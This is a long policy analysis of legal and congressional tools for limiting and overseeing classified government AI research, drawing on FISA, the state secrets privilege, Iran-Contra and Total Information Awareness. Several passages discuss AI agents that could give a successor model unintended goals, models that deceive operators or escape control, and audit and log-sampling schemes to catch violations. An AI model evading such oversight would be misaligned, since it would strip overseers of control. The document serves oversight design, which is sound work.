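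The law worked better as oversight than as a remedy. It got civilian inspectors from another agency into one of the country's most secret bases, which is a useful precedent for sending cleared staff from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into a classified data center. But the inspection followed a lawsuit by people who said they had breathed the smoke. A data center where AI agents do most of the work would have fewer witnesses, and a dangerous training run might not injure them.

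### Why courts rarely enforce these laws

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 expansion of FISA. They said the NSA was likely to intercept their calls with people abroad, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court required them to show that interception was "certainly impending". They could not do so because the surveillance was secret, and the Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing.

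Standing would be even harder to establish in the reference case. An unsupervised training run puts the public at risk, but it harms no particular person until something goes wrong. Congress could create a right to sue, but the Supreme Court has held that a statutory right alone does not supply the injury that standing requires.

A plaintiff with standing may still lose to the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold military secrets from a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and that the court must find a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose such secrets. As Rymer explained, the privilege is then absolute, however badly the plaintiff needs the evidence. The case usually continues without that evidence, but a judge must dismiss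 it if the subject of the suit is a secret.

The court dismissed the Area 51 suit on that last ground. The Air Force would not even say whether the base held any hazardous waste, relying on the "mosaic" theory that facts harmless on their own can be kept secret if an adversary could combine them into a revealing picture. The same theory would cover most of the evidence about a classified training run, because a rival could use chip counts, electricity use and staff numbers to estimate what the agency is building.

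The workers argued that Congress had replaced the privilege by giving the president a power of exemption. The appeals court disagreed because the exemption excuses a facility from a rule, while the privilege only protects evidence in court. The Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential* reports that Judge Wallace Tashima wrote in a separate opinion that secrecy was proper but should require an order from the president, not a subordinate's declaration. The Supreme Court similarly held in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) that FISA's procedure for reviewing secret evidence did not displace the privilege. A research limit would therefore need to say explicitly that a judge may examine classified evidence in private and decide the case on it.

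*Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) shows how a law can bind an agency without any court being able to check compliance. The Navy had built bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and its policy was never to confirm or deny where it kept them. Environmental law required a published impact statement if the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons there. The Supreme Court held that the Navy had to consider the environmental effects internally but did not have to publish classified material. Because the Navy would not say whether it had proposed to store weapons there, its compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny". A duty to assess the risks of a secret training run could be just as impossible to enforce in court unless the assessment goes to someone outside the agency.

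The government can enforce criminal penalties without an injured plaintiff, but federal prosecutors work for the president. A later administration could bring charges, which gives officials some reason to be careful. Officials who were charged would probably argue that they relied on legal advice, as the Detainee Treatment Act expressly allows interrogators to do. The president could also pardon them.

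### Can Congress bind the commander in chief?

The constitutional objection is that Congress may not dictate how the armed forces defend the country, because Article II makes the president commander in chief. Yoo's surveillance opinion relied on a strong version of this view. In 2002 the appeals court for FISA cases lent this view some support by remarking that FISA could not encroach on the president's constitutional power, though the court did not need to decide the point.

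Courts usually begin with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has been silent, the president and Congress may share authority, and the result depends on circumstances.
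3. If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president then wins only if the Constitution gives the president the power and denies it to Congress.

An agency that trained a successor model today would probably be in Jackson's first or second category, depending on what Congress thought it was paying for. A clear research limit would move it into the third. Congress had this in mind when it wrote FISA, and the conference report cited the third category.

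The president can still win in court even when a statute is against him. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a passport law because it contradicted the president's position on who governs Jerusalem. But that case concerned the power to recognize foreign governments, which the Court found belonged to the president alone. Military power, by contrast, is divided between the president and Congress, which can raise and fund armies and make rules for "the land and naval Forces". In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a ship on President Adams's orders, because Congress had authorized seizures only of ships sailing to French ports and this one was leaving one.

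The objection is strongest for decisions in battle, such as which target to strike. Training a model over 90 days in a data center is much closer to developing a weapon, which Congress has restricted before. From 1993 to 2003, a law barred the Energy Department from research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield under five kilotons. The department did this kind of work in classified laboratories. The Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the limit, and Congress did. The law is probably the closest precedent for a research limit on a secret program, although the administration's compliance does not prove that a court would have upheld it.

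Rules on access to secrets face a harder constitutional test. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the power to control classified information comes primarily from the president's role as commander in chief. An administration could cite *Egan* against a law that gave outside inspectors access without a need-to-know decision. The usual reply is that the Court was describing what happens "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could make the research limit legally separable from the access rules, so that the limit would survive if a court struck those rules down. It could also forbid spending on any run that an inspector had not seen, because its control over money is harder to dispute.

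### Current rules and bills on military AI

President Biden's main policy on national security AI was National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. A companion framework banned certain uses, such as removing human decisions from nuclear launches, and required safeguards for other risky ones. The memorandum directed the Commerce Department to test whether companies' models could automate the development of other dangerous models, but it did not stop agencies from automating their own research.

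President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticized the old policy for its "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC described the change as "removing guardrails" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2026), but Klare saw the new memorandum as part of a more careful approach by the Trump administration in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). A president can easily cancel a memorandum, as Trump did, and NSPM-11 expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

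NSPM-11 bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The rule does not cover how agencies do the research.

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some systems before formal development and again before fielding, so the directive affects some weapons research. It excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the model in the reference case.

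Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Defense Department had triggered the full review process before the 2023 update. NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until early September 2026, to rewrite the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force.

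Contracts have also limited how agencies use AI, but the Pentagon is trying to remove those limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the department took what Liang called unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The department would presumably also object to terms that barred agents from training a successor model. Under an "any lawful use" policy, only the law limits how the department uses a model, and no current federal law forbids automated AI research.

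Several Democratic senators proposed laws on military AI between March and June, including these three:

- **Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.** The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, monitoring people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date, so the Pentagon could not loosen that part of the law by rewriting the directive.
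- **Adam Schiff of California.** The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a review of autonomous weapons and records of how commanders select targets. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to watch people engaged in constitutionally protected activities such as protests, the Miami Herald reported.
- **Kirsten Gillibrand of New York.** The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the department to "develop, procure, field, or employ" most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as some supervised systems that intercept incoming attacks.

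Of these three bills, Gillibrand's goes furthest into research. Its list of reportable incidents includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". A contractor that discovered this behavior in a model would have seven days to report it to the Pentagon, which would have another seven to notify the armed services committees. However, the behavior is reportable only if nobody has already disclosed it to the department. In the reference case, the department deliberately set its agents to work on the successor, so it would have nothing to report.

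The annual defense authorization bill is more likely to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June that would write the existing weapons review into law, ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and require records of the data and logic behind target selection. Liang reported that the Senate version largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the House version gives the Pentagon more deference. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

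An amendment drafted for the House bill would have barred the department from spending money to "procure, develop, deploy, operate" AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if the police did it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is a useful model because it covers development and works through funding. But like Gillibrand's weapons ban, it restricts what agencies may build without limiting how much of the research they may hand over to AI. None of these rules or bills would stop the run in the reference case.

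### Designing an exemption

A research limit for secret agencies will almost certainly need to deal with emergencies. Existing laws and proposals take very different approaches:

| Rule | Who can lift it | For how long | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 interrogation limits | Only Congress, by changing the law | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Hazardous waste law | The president | One year, renewable | Congress, each January |
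| Slotkin's limit on autonomous weapons | The defense secretary, in person | One year, renewable | Congress, within five days |
| Gillibrand's ban on autonomous weapons | Congress, by passing a resolution that becomes law | Three years, renewable | The armed services committees, in advance |
| NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts with uncooperative companies | The agency head | Up to one year | Two White House aides, within 30 days |
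| July FRONTIER Act's exclusion of lawful federal activity | Nobody needs to act | No limit | Nobody |

The argument against including an exemption is that officials could stretch it. Having none has worked reasonably well for interrogation, where only methods on a closed list are allowed. But a president who thinks the limit endangers the country may ignore it and rely on a secret legal opinion, as Bush did with FISA. An exemption clause gives that president a lawful option that leaves a signed record.

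The signed record does not guarantee restraint. The hazardous waste exemption expires after a year, but presidents renewed it for Groom Lake in 2000 (FAS), 2001 (FAS) and 2002 (White House) in almost the same words. A yearly renewal can become a formality, especially if the only people who could object never see the reasons. A year is also too long for AI research, because the agency in the reference case could complete four successive runs in that time. The January report to Congress could arrive months after a run ended.

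Slotkin's waiver would reach Congress much sooner. The secretary would also have to certify that a weapon was no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators were to make errors. An equivalent test for automated research seems hard to devise, since nobody has reliably measured how often AI agents give a successor unintended goals.

Gillibrand's approach gives Congress a real veto, because an exemption would take effect only if Congress passed a new law approving it. Congress can impose this requirement, although since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it has not been able to cancel an executive decision by a vote in one chamber. Her bill would require a committee to release the approval resolution within 20 days of its introduction and would limit Senate debate to 10 hours. The resolution's prescribed text identifies the weapon only by the date of the Pentagon's request,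 which has a classified annex. Congress could approve a secret training run the same way, although another clause in the bill requires the resolution to name the system.

A research limit would probably work best with separate rules for secrecy and safety. The president could exempt a program from public disclosure for a year, as Clinton did, while cleared officials continued to inspect it. An exemption from the limit itself would cover a single training run and require a resolution from Congress before the run began.

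For emergencies, Congress could copy FISA's 15-day war clause and let the president start a run while lawmakers debate it. Even 15 days would be long enough for the machine in the reference case to perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the July FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. An emergency clause should therefore limit computing as well as time, and require the agency to stop the run if Congress has not approved it by the deadline.

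## Legislative intelligence and defense committees

Committees of Congress examine secret programs every year, while courts seldom do. Members of Congress may see classified information without a background investigation because they hold elected office, and they decide how much money each program gets. If a limit on AI research required agencies to report to someone outside the executive branch, the intelligence and defense committees would be the obvious recipients.

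### How committees learn of secret programs

Until the mid-1970s, Congress mostly trusted the spy agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Then reporters revealed that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War and interfered in Chile's elections. Congress investigated and set up permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977.

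Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning, and to report illegal ones promptly. The law gives agencies no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. However, agencies do not need the committees' approval before beginning an activity.

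More specific rules cover the most closely held programs:

| Type of program | Who hears of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access program (intelligence) | Designated committees and congressional leaders | Before it starts, then at least twice a year |
| Special access program (defense) | Armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts, then every March |
| Special access program with a waiver | Chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | The same schedule |
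| Covert action in extraordinary circumstances | Eight congressional leaders | Normally before it starts |

The rules for controlled access programs are the most detailed. An agency must notify Congress before it creates even a compartment or subcompartment (a walled-off part of a program with its own access list) or spends money on it. It must also give notice before moving a capability out of a program, unless it faces an urgent counterintelligence problem or needs to keep access during a reorganization. Each year it lists its active compartments and those it closed.

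The defense rule, 10 U.S.C. 119, dates from 1987. It requires the Pentagon to report each year to the defense committees on each special access program, including its milestones and costs. The secretary of defense can waive parts of the report but must still give them to the committees' senior members.

The eight-leader rule applies to covert action, which means influencing events abroad while hiding the American role. The eight are the party leaders in both chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Training a model in a domestic data center is not covert action, so the rule should not apply to the reference case. However, after 2001 the Bush administration briefed only these leaders, and sometimes fewer, on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, which was not covert action either.

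If the defense agency in the reference case were the NSA, it would report to the intelligence committees, while a military research agency would report to the armed services committees. If a program drew on both agencies, each set of committees might see only part of it. In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs for space "that impede oversight". The committee has relied on one-time briefings into selected military space projects.

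None of these rules requires an agency to say who or what is doing the research, so an agency could give proper notice without mentioning the AI agents.

### How committees can stop a program

Congress funds intelligence in two steps. An authorization act approves activities and sets spending limits, and an appropriations act supplies the money. The National Security Act requires Congress to authorize intelligence activities specifically, and agencies may not use other funds for an activity that Congress has refused to fund. Most intelligence money is in the defense spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts that bill at nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies together. The appropriators can therefore end a program that the intelligence committees like, or keep funding one that those committees distrust.

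A classified schedule lists the amount for each program and, as the Senate Intelligence Committee explained, "has the legal status of public law". A longer classified annex contains the committee's instructions. In a statement on the previous year's act, Congress told the executive branch that it "shall comply with" the directions in both committees' reports. Such instructions carry less legal weight than the schedule, but an agency that ignores them will face the same committee at budget time. Congress could use the schedule to cut all funding for a secret training run without revealing that the run existed.

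The same secrecy makes it hard for other members to check the committee's work. An investigator hired by the House intelligence committee found that Representative Randy "Duke" Cunningham had slipped contracts for friends into classified spending bills, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Investigator* (2006). Members outside the committee could not see the details of those bills. An agency with one well-placed ally could use the same method to fund an AI program.

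Committee members who object to a program may not get a debate. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, filed two amendments to the bill's classified annex about activities that troubled him, which the public still does not know about. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed a deadline, and the committee's nine Republicans outvoted the other eight members to uphold the ruling. The committee then approved the bill 14–3. Wyden wrote that he had filed the amendments five days before the meeting, and that in more than 25 years on the committee he could not recall it refusing to consider an annex amendment.

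Congress can also ban an activity in a public law. This is its strongest tool, because every member can read the ban and a later majority must vote to remove it. But bans attached to spending bills usually last only a year, and an agency may find money or staff that the ban does not cover.

### The Boland amendments

In the early 1980s the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, wrote a series of limits on this support. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of" overthrowing the government. The Reagan administration said its purpose was to stop Nicaragua from arming rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued. Congress capped the aid at $24 million for the following year. In October 1984 it barred the CIA, the Pentagon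 and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from directly or indirectly supporting the Contras' military operations.

The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, then took over. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North arranged weapons and supplies, and the lawyer for a White House oversight board advised that the ban did not cover the council. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and about $3.8 million more came from secret sales of American missiles to Iran. In a January 1986 order, President Reagan approved the Iran sales and told the CIA director not to inform Congress. That August, North lied to members of the House committee when they asked about the Contras.

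The committees learned of the arms sales in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. Several officials were later convicted or pleaded guilty. Courts overturned the convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others in 1992.

The 1984 ban took the CIA out of most of the operation, and North's substitute was smaller and clumsier. But the ban covered only a list of agencies and money from Congress. A research limit designed the same way would not stop a White House office from directing the agents, or a friendly company or government from donating the computing. Money from outside the budget is still an issue. The Senate's current intelligence bill would let the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, use such funds for some arrangements with foreign countries. A ban on AI research should therefore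 apply to anyone acting for the government and to resources from any source.

### Total Information Awareness

The closest case to a limit on AI research began in January 2002, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put Poindexter in charge of a new Information Awareness Office. Under its main program, Total Information Awareness, researchers wanted to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge collections of records, which might include Americans' travel, purchases and medical histories. DARPA planned to spend about $54 million on the core program from 2003 through 2005, and more on related projects. Much of the testing used invented data, but military intelligence analysts also tried the prototype on real foreign intelligence.

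Journalists were able to describe the program in detail in November 2002 because it was unclassified. Congress responded in February 2003 with a law that Wyden had proposed. The law would stop research money in 90 days unless the Pentagon sent Congress a full report or the president certified that stopping would endanger national security. It also restricted use of the technology on Americans without Congress's specific approval. The Pentagon delivered its report in May, having renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness.

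In July 2003, senators publicized another project of Poindexter's Pentagon office, a market where traders could bet on events such as terrorist attacks, and Poindexter resigned. In the defense spending act that President George W. Bush signed on September 30, Congress banned all spending on Terrorism Information Awareness. The ban applied to every federal agency and covered the program's individual components and "any successor program". Congressional negotiators also ordered the Pentagon to close Poindexter's office immediately.

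The same section of the act exempted from the ban "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which the classified annex described. Agencies could deploy those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. The act did not similarly limit research.

The journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* in February 2006 that two of the most important parts of the program had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters. One was the prototype that tied the various tools together, which a contractor had been building under a $19 million contract and which was renamed "Basketball". The other, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed from Genoa II to "Topsail". Some of the same contractors kept working on them. Harris later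 wrote that DARPA's research on protecting privacy was not carried over.

Earlier that month, Wyden had asked intelligence officials at a public hearing whether the research had gone to other agencies. General Michael Hayden, the deputy director of national intelligence, said he would like to answer in closed session.

The agencies do not seem to have broken the law, since Congress wrote the exception. Members who knew what was in the annex may have considered it a good compromise, because it ended the open-ended plan to search Americans' records, kept tools for tracking foreign terrorists, and restricted how agencies could use those tools. But the research continued where few members and no journalists could follow it, apparently without the work on safeguards.

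This compromise would work much less well for AI research. A tool for searching records does most of its harm when someone uses it on people, so limiting its use can prevent much of the harm while research continues. But a successor model that evades control could do harm before anyone decides to use it. Moving its training to another agency and promising not to deploy the result would not remove that danger.

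The 2003 ban also shows that a research limit would have to define its subject carefully. Congress named a program and added "any successor program", which raised the question of whether Basketball was a successor. A ban on training above a set number of operations while AI agents choose the experiments would avoid that question, because renaming a program does not change the number of operations it uses. Any exception should appear in the public text with its own computing ceiling, even if the details are in the annex.

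Congress has since made it harder to move a program without telling the committees. An agency that took a model out of a controlled access program would now have to notify them. But Total Information Awareness moved from an open program into a classified one. In a similar transfer today, the receiving agency would have to give specific notice only if it created a new program or compartment for the work. If it used an existing one, the committees might not learn of the transfer until their next briefing, up to six months later.

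### The Senate interrogation study

Even a committee with a broad right to information can depend on an agency's cooperation. Most members of the Senate intelligence committee first heard about the CIA's interrogation program in September 2006, more than four years after it began, on the day President Bush described it to the public. In March 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the committee voted 14–1 to investigate.

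The CIA would not send its files to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee's staff had to read them in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on a network the agency had built, after contractors had screened every document. The staff eventually received more than six million pages. In 2010 the CIA removed about 920 documents it had already provided.

The committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages in December 2012. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how its staff had obtained an internal agency review. CIA Director John Brennan at first dismissed the accusation. The agency's inspector general then found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network, and Brennan apologized. A board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline.

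The Senate Intelligence Committee's December 2014 summary of its study of CIA interrogation contributed to the 2016 interrogation limits. However, the CIA program had already ended when the study began, and the staff took 45 months to produce the report, far longer than an AI training run takes.

Computers can record every AI experiment as it happens, which helps investigators. A committee would need its own copy of those records from the start, on machines that the agency could not search or edit.

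### The phone records program

Committees may also know about a program for years and let it continue. The NSA started collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. From May 2006, the NSA collected them under orders from the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. The orders relied on a section of the Patriot Act that let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court secretly accepted that practically everyone's records were relevant.

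The intelligence committees knew this long before the public did. When the section came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, the administration prepared classified papers explaining the program and asked the committees to make them available to all members of Congress. The House intelligence committee did not share the 2011 paper, and as a result many representatives voted to renew the law without knowing what it allowed.

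Wyden and Senator Mark Udall of Colorado objected but could not lawfully tell the public why. Wyden warned the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. They learned in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order to the *Guardian*. The next month the House narrowly voted 217–205 against cutting off the program's funding. In June 2015 Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection, which the government's privacy board had judged to be of little use.

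Most of the members who renewed the law had not examined the program. This weakens the argument that the committee system worked as designed because elected members examined the program and a majority supported it, though that argument is reasonable for a program with clear legal authority. A duty to notify committees also leaves opponents to assemble a majority in secret, whereas a statutory limit requires the agency to persuade a majority to lift it.

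### Britain's committee

Britain gives the job to one body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the opposition leader, and Parliament appoints them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the agencies must give the committee the information it requests unless a minister vetoes it. Unlike American law, British law does not require the agencies to volunteer their plans. The committee can examine past operations of significant national interest but generally needs the government's agreement to look at current ones. It does not control any agency's budget.

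The government has used these powers to obstruct inquiries. In 2018 the committee ended its investigation of how British agencies had treated detainees after September 11, because the government would not let it question the officers involved. In October 2019 the committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a finished report on Russian interference. Johnson did not clear it until after the December election, and the public saw it only in July 2020. That month the members chose Julian Lewis as chair over Johnson's preferred candidate, and Johnson's party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group. Lewis remained chair, so the committee does have some independence.

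A British agency could argue that a training run was a current operation. The committee could reply that the run was a matter of policy or spending, which it may examine at any time. Even then, a minister could withhold the records. A military laboratory outside the intelligence agencies would probably not be in the committee's remit. The American committees' main advantage over this system is their control of money.

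### The 2026 intelligence bills and an AI committee

The American committees have had trouble using that control because they cannot always see where the money goes. In October 2026 a former CIA official, David Rush, admitted creating fake classified programs to divert nearly $200 million, some of which went to gold bars and Florida mansions, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme*. The CIA had found evidence in an internal investigation and passed it to law enforcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program*.

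House members introduced the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 9, after Rush's arrest. It would prohibit intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) linked this measure to the Rush case when it approved the bill on July 20. The bill describes the amount of intelligence funding missing from budget documents as "significant" (quoted in Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026) and would require a complete and accurate cost for every program, project and activity. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but only one has earned a clean audit.

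Better accounts would help the committees find a large AI data center, but would reveal much less about what ran there. The reference run needs about 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Renting them at $3 an hour would cost about $650 million, more than three times what Rush diverted. But if the agency already owned the chips, the main extra cost would be electricity, about $26 million at two kilowatts per chip and six cents per kilowatt-hour. An agency could easily include that in the data center's ordinary running costs, so the House rule would need to count computing time as well as money.

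The House bill would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and significantly increase funding for their use of frontier models. Public summaries of the bill do not mention a limit on automated research.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) comes closer to a duty to report AI use. Section 705 would require a classified report on any "novel use" of AI that an intelligence agency is considering for the next year. The first report would be due 90 days after the bill became law, with another every 180 days until October 2032. Each would cover hardware needs, risks, safeguards, tests and extra costs.

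Letting AI agents run AI research could count as a novel use, since the term includes any capability missing from an agency's inventory of AI uses. But an agency whose inventory already listed "software development" might argue that the use was not new. The section covers only intelligence agencies, so a military laboratory outside that group would not have to report.

Another section of the Senate bill would require the director of national intelligence to consider rules for logging what AI agents do to intelligence data and for reversing unauthorized actions. It would also bar other departments from using intelligence data in agent systems until the director had reviewed the agencies' access controls. A research limit could similarly forbid a training run until the committees had received a complete notice.

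The Senate bill would also reduce oversight by ending Senate confirmation of the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Wyden objected that these lawyers advise on secret and potentially controversial activities. They could also be asked whether a research limit applied to a particular run.

Some senators want a separate AI committee. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Democratic leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. Senate Democrats were debating at the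 time how to pass AI rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research. Congress has a precedent in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear weapons program for three decades.

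A new committee could develop expertise that the existing ones lack. But Hickenlooper's letter is about companies, and its only request related to secrecy is to reduce national security risks such as cyberattacks. Unless the resolution creating the committee gave it access to special access programs, it would know far more about companies such as OpenAI than about the Pentagon's classified AI work. The intelligence and armed services committees might resist sharing that access.

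### What an AI notification duty would contain

Congress could combine the best parts of these rules into one duty for every government developer and contractor. The trigger should depend on what an agency does, whatever it calls the program. Notice would be due before:

- training that will use more than 10^26 operations, counting related runs over 12 months together so that an agency cannot split one large run into small ones;
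- any research using more than 10^25 operations in which AI agents choose or judge experiments on a successor model;
- moving a covered model, its agents or their code to another program, agency, contractor or government.

The lower threshold for agents is necessary because much of the important research happens in small experiments before the final run. The last trigger would have applied to the transfers of 2003.

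The normal deadline for notifying Congress could be 30 days before the work starts, as it is for new special access programs. A deadline tied to crossing the threshold would be too late, since the machine in the reference case would pass 10^26 operations in nine days. In an emergency, the agency could start first and notify Congress within 48 hours, but would have to pause at 10^26 operations until it had briefed the members.

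Later reports should be due after a set amount of computing instead of at fixed intervals. A report after every 3 × 10^26 operations would be due about every 27 days in the reference case, and more often if the agency bought a faster machine. If a model deceived its operators or escaped their control, the agency would have 72 hours to report it, the same deadline that the July FRONTIER Act sets for companies.

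Besides a program's name and cost and the items in the Senate's section 705, the notice should give the planned number of computing operations, the location of the chips, and the test results that would halt the run. It should list the decisions that AI agents may make alone and name the official responsible for the rest. It should also count donated computing and foreign money, which the Boland amendments failed to stop. The notice should include the full text of any legal opinion on whether the research limit applies, because members misled by a secret interpretation cannot judge whether an agency is obeying the law.

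Notice could go to the chair and senior minority member of the intelligence committee, the armed services committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee in each chamber. These twelve members would cover both military and intelligence programs. Agencies would worry about leaks, but many of the twelve already receive comparable secrets. Since a committee by itself cannot constitutionally veto an agency's decision, Congress should forbid spending on any run until the agency has delivered a complete notice. The twelve would then have 30 days to seek a change in the law or the budget.

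The committees would also need staff who could understand the notice. The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and cited members' unfamiliarity with the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate has since abolished the eight-year term limit on its intelligence committee and funded an aide for each member. Few of these aides could audit a training run. Congress closed its technical advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

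A permanent team of about ten machine learning engineers with security clearances would be a reasonable start, and it could bring in outside specialists for particular cases. The Senate Intelligence Committee already favors faster clearances or one-time access for leading AI researchers, but its purpose is to let the government share information about foreign threats with them. The law would have to name the team as a recipient of even the most restricted notices. Otherwise, agencies could brief the twelve members without their experts.

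Ten engineers could not read everything the agents wrote, but they could check experiments at random. If 1 percent of the experiments broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The engineers would have to choose the sample themselves and know how to recognize a violation. They would also need complete logs, which they could check against the machine's capacity. If the logs accounted for 6 × 10^26 operations but the chips had been busy enough to perform 10^27, the agency would have to explain the difference.

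## Oversight of nuclear weapons research, 1946 to 1977

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw nuclear weapons research for Congress from 1946 to 1977. It had its own technical staff, controlled all legislation on this secret technology, and took part in most of the important decisions about it. In 1949 the government's own scientists proposed not developing the hydrogen bomb, which they thought could threaten humanity, but the committee's chairman led the campaign to build it.

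### The commission and the committee

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners whom the president could remove. The AEC owned the weapons laboratories, made the explosive material and controlled access to atomic secrets. It needed the president's consent at least once a year to produce bombs, but it usually decided for itself which new types to develop. A 1954 act opened nuclear power to private companies, and the AEC then both promoted and licensed their reactors. According to Walker (1997), the AEC was the federal agency mainly responsible for protecting the public from civilian nuclear hazards until 1975.

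The 1946 act also created the joint committee. Each chamber supplied nine members, at most five of them from the same party. During the war, officials had hidden the bomb's funding in several agencies' budgets, and four committee chairmen who knew the secret had approved it. That arrangement may have been the model for the new committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether a similar committee could oversee intelligence.

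The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress reused for the intelligence committees in the 1970s. From 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters, and every other agency had to answer the committee's questions about its atomic work. The committee could borrow the AEC's staff and classify its own documents. It employed about 20 people, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

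These rights gave members information that other senior legislators could not get. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

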